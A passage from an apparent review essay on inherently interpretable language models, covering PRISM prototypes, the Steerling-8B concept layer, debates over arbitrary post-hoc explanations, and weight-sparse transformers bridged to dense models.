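Ley and colleagues also tried adding prototypes to an ordinary model after training. They kept the model's main layers and trained the prototypes, a new head and, in some runs, a small adapter between the layers and the head. The resulting model had about the same prediction loss as a PRISM model trained from the start (1.249 and 1.251), but its prototypes were much further from real token vectors. The average best match for a prototype was 0.473 in the strongest run, compared with 0.987 for PRISM, where 1 means an exact match in direction.

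This suggests that joint training changes the embedding rather than just revealing prototypes that were already there. The fitting method could also explain part of the gap, since cluster centres, which KMEx uses, lie among the existing vectors and might have given closer matches.

Other tests support the same conclusion. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed PRISM's final vectors more accurately than the ordinary model's, and using the reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.262 in PRISM and 0.470 in the ordinary model. In PRISM's late layers, tokens with similar vectors also tended to share prototypes, and this relationship was much weaker in the ordinary model. However, Ley and colleagues defined sharing by PRISM's own prototypes, so a second PRISM model trained from another seed might also score lower than the first, and the comparison did not include such a model.

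A small controller trained to correct a frozen PRISM model by strengthening or weakening its active prototypes raised average accuracy on four question sets by 2.72 points. A controller that used sparse autoencoder concepts from the same model raised it by 0.32 points. But the autoencoder had been trained on only 10 million tokens, and the prototypes on 10 billion. Both controllers were tested on PRISM, so the results don't show how well the same edits would work on an ordinary frozen model.

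In a larger test, the researchers suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content. The average rating for such content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, while text quality hardly changed. Another language model rated both the sexual content and the text quality. The intervention subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, which reversed its effect and made it four times as strong, rather than just switching it off. The result shows that prototypes are useful controls, but not that the model's unwanted behaviour came only from those 86.

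### Named concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use named concepts instead of prototypes. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes from Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models and also took part in the PRISM research. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and learns by filling in hidden tokens. Between its main layers and its head is a concept layer, which makes the score of each possible token $y$ a sum:

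$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains.

Steerling-8B's concept names come from a system called Atlas. A language model first attached free-form tags to 44 million short passages. Atlas grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, such as a scientific topic or a tone of writing, then trained a smaller system to label the training text. While Steerling-8B learned to predict tokens, extra losses aligned its concepts with these labels. This makes the names more stable than names added after training, but a label may reflect only a slight presence of the concept, because Atlas's quality checks counted a label as correct if the concept was at least minimally present in the passage.

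Steerling-8B, whose concept layer makes up 4% of its parameters, was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues report that its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differed in their data and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the concept layer. To measure that effect, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the layer and found a small penalty that didn't grow as they increased computing power a thousandfold.

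They also report that, with more computing power, the models predicted the concept labels better and based more of each prediction on the concepts. Training directly encourages both, so neither result shows that an ordinary model would use the same concepts.

### Which guarantees depend on training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues set five conditions for an inherently interpretable model. The explained quantities must be part of the model's computation, and the explanation must correctly predict the effect of changing them. Training must have included such changes. People must be able to understand the quantities from their descriptions, and together the quantities must account for enough of the prediction.

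Post-hoc methods can meet the first two conditions in a frozen network's last layer. If a researcher splits the class vector exactly, removing a part changes the score by exactly that part's contribution. The harder conditions concern meaning and coverage, and building the explanation into the network doesn't guarantee that it meets them. ProtoPNet's prototypes are part of its computation, but the pictures of them can still mislead people. Named concepts can also leak information. In the Steerling paper's example, a concept labelled "sports" carries hidden information about gender.

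Steerling-8B has a clearer advantage on the third condition because it learned from text with hidden tokens. A researcher can hide a word and measure the effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. An ordinary image classifier could gain the same advantage from training on partly hidden pictures, without prototypes or named concepts.

The guarantees also stop at the concept layer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and the formula doesn't show how the earlier layers calculate each concept's strength.

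### Whether a post-hoc explanation is arbitrary

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues also object that even a faithful post-hoc explanation of one model is arbitrary, because the same training procedure can produce equally accurate models with contradictory explanations. They propose giving every model the same list of concepts and the same formula for adding them up.

The conclusion doesn't follow for an auditor, who needs to know about the particular member of the Rashomon set that a hospital deployed. Chance may determine which network that is, but that network makes the decisions. If it missed a tumour because it relied on a mark at the edge of the scan, attributing the error to that mark is correct even if a network trained from another seed would have ignored it.

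A shared list of concepts doesn't stop explanations from varying between training runs either. Feng and colleagues' concept bottleneck models learned from the same labelled concepts, but models trained from different seeds relied on different ones. Two separately trained copies of Steerling-8B could likewise assign the concept "medicine" different contributions to the same answer. The shared names would make these differences easier to see.

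The objection is stronger when someone draws a general conclusion from one network. A biologist who wants to know which marks distinguish two sparrows shouldn't rely on a single classifier, and neither should a researcher studying what ordinary training tends to produce. The same applies to a bank that tells a rejected applicant what to change and then replaces its model before the applicant returns. The remedy in each case is to compare several trained networks, whether or not their explanations are built in.

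### Bridges to an existing model

An auditor might still learn from an interpretable substitute if researchers could connect it to the deployed model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a way to do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

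With so few connections, the computation is easier to follow. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit (part of the network) that could still perform the task when they fixed everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same prediction loss. In one task, a model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model used one unit to detect an opening quotation mark and another to record whether it was single or double, then copied that record to the end.

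To explain an existing dense model, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a new sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges, one before each main step of every layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. Training penalises errors in both translations. It also runs mixtures of the two models, in which the computation starts in one and continues in the other, and penalises answers that differ from the dense model's.

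They tested the bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, the text opened with a double quotation mark. They found the channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of mark, set it to the value for a single mark, and used the bridge to translate this change and apply it to the dense model. The probability that the dense model would close with a single mark rose steeply. In the second task, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while", and so end it with a colon. The probability of a colon rose less steeply.

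These results show that an interpretable change in one model can have the expected effect in another. They are stronger evidence of shared use than a probe would give, because the researchers changed the dense model's activations and measured the effect on its answer. But testing two hand-picked channels can't show that the dense model follows the same circuit. The sparse model was also trained to imitate the dense one, so their similarity doesn't show what the two would have learned separately.

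Another experiment gives some evidence on whether separately trained models learn the same mechanism. A sparse model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would weaken the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may use a similar average, although another mechanism could fail in the same way.

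Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They suggest building a bridged model only for a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. A sparse model may also take less guesswork to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in dense models. For an auditor, though, those explanations describe the deployed model only as accurately as the bridges translate between the two models.
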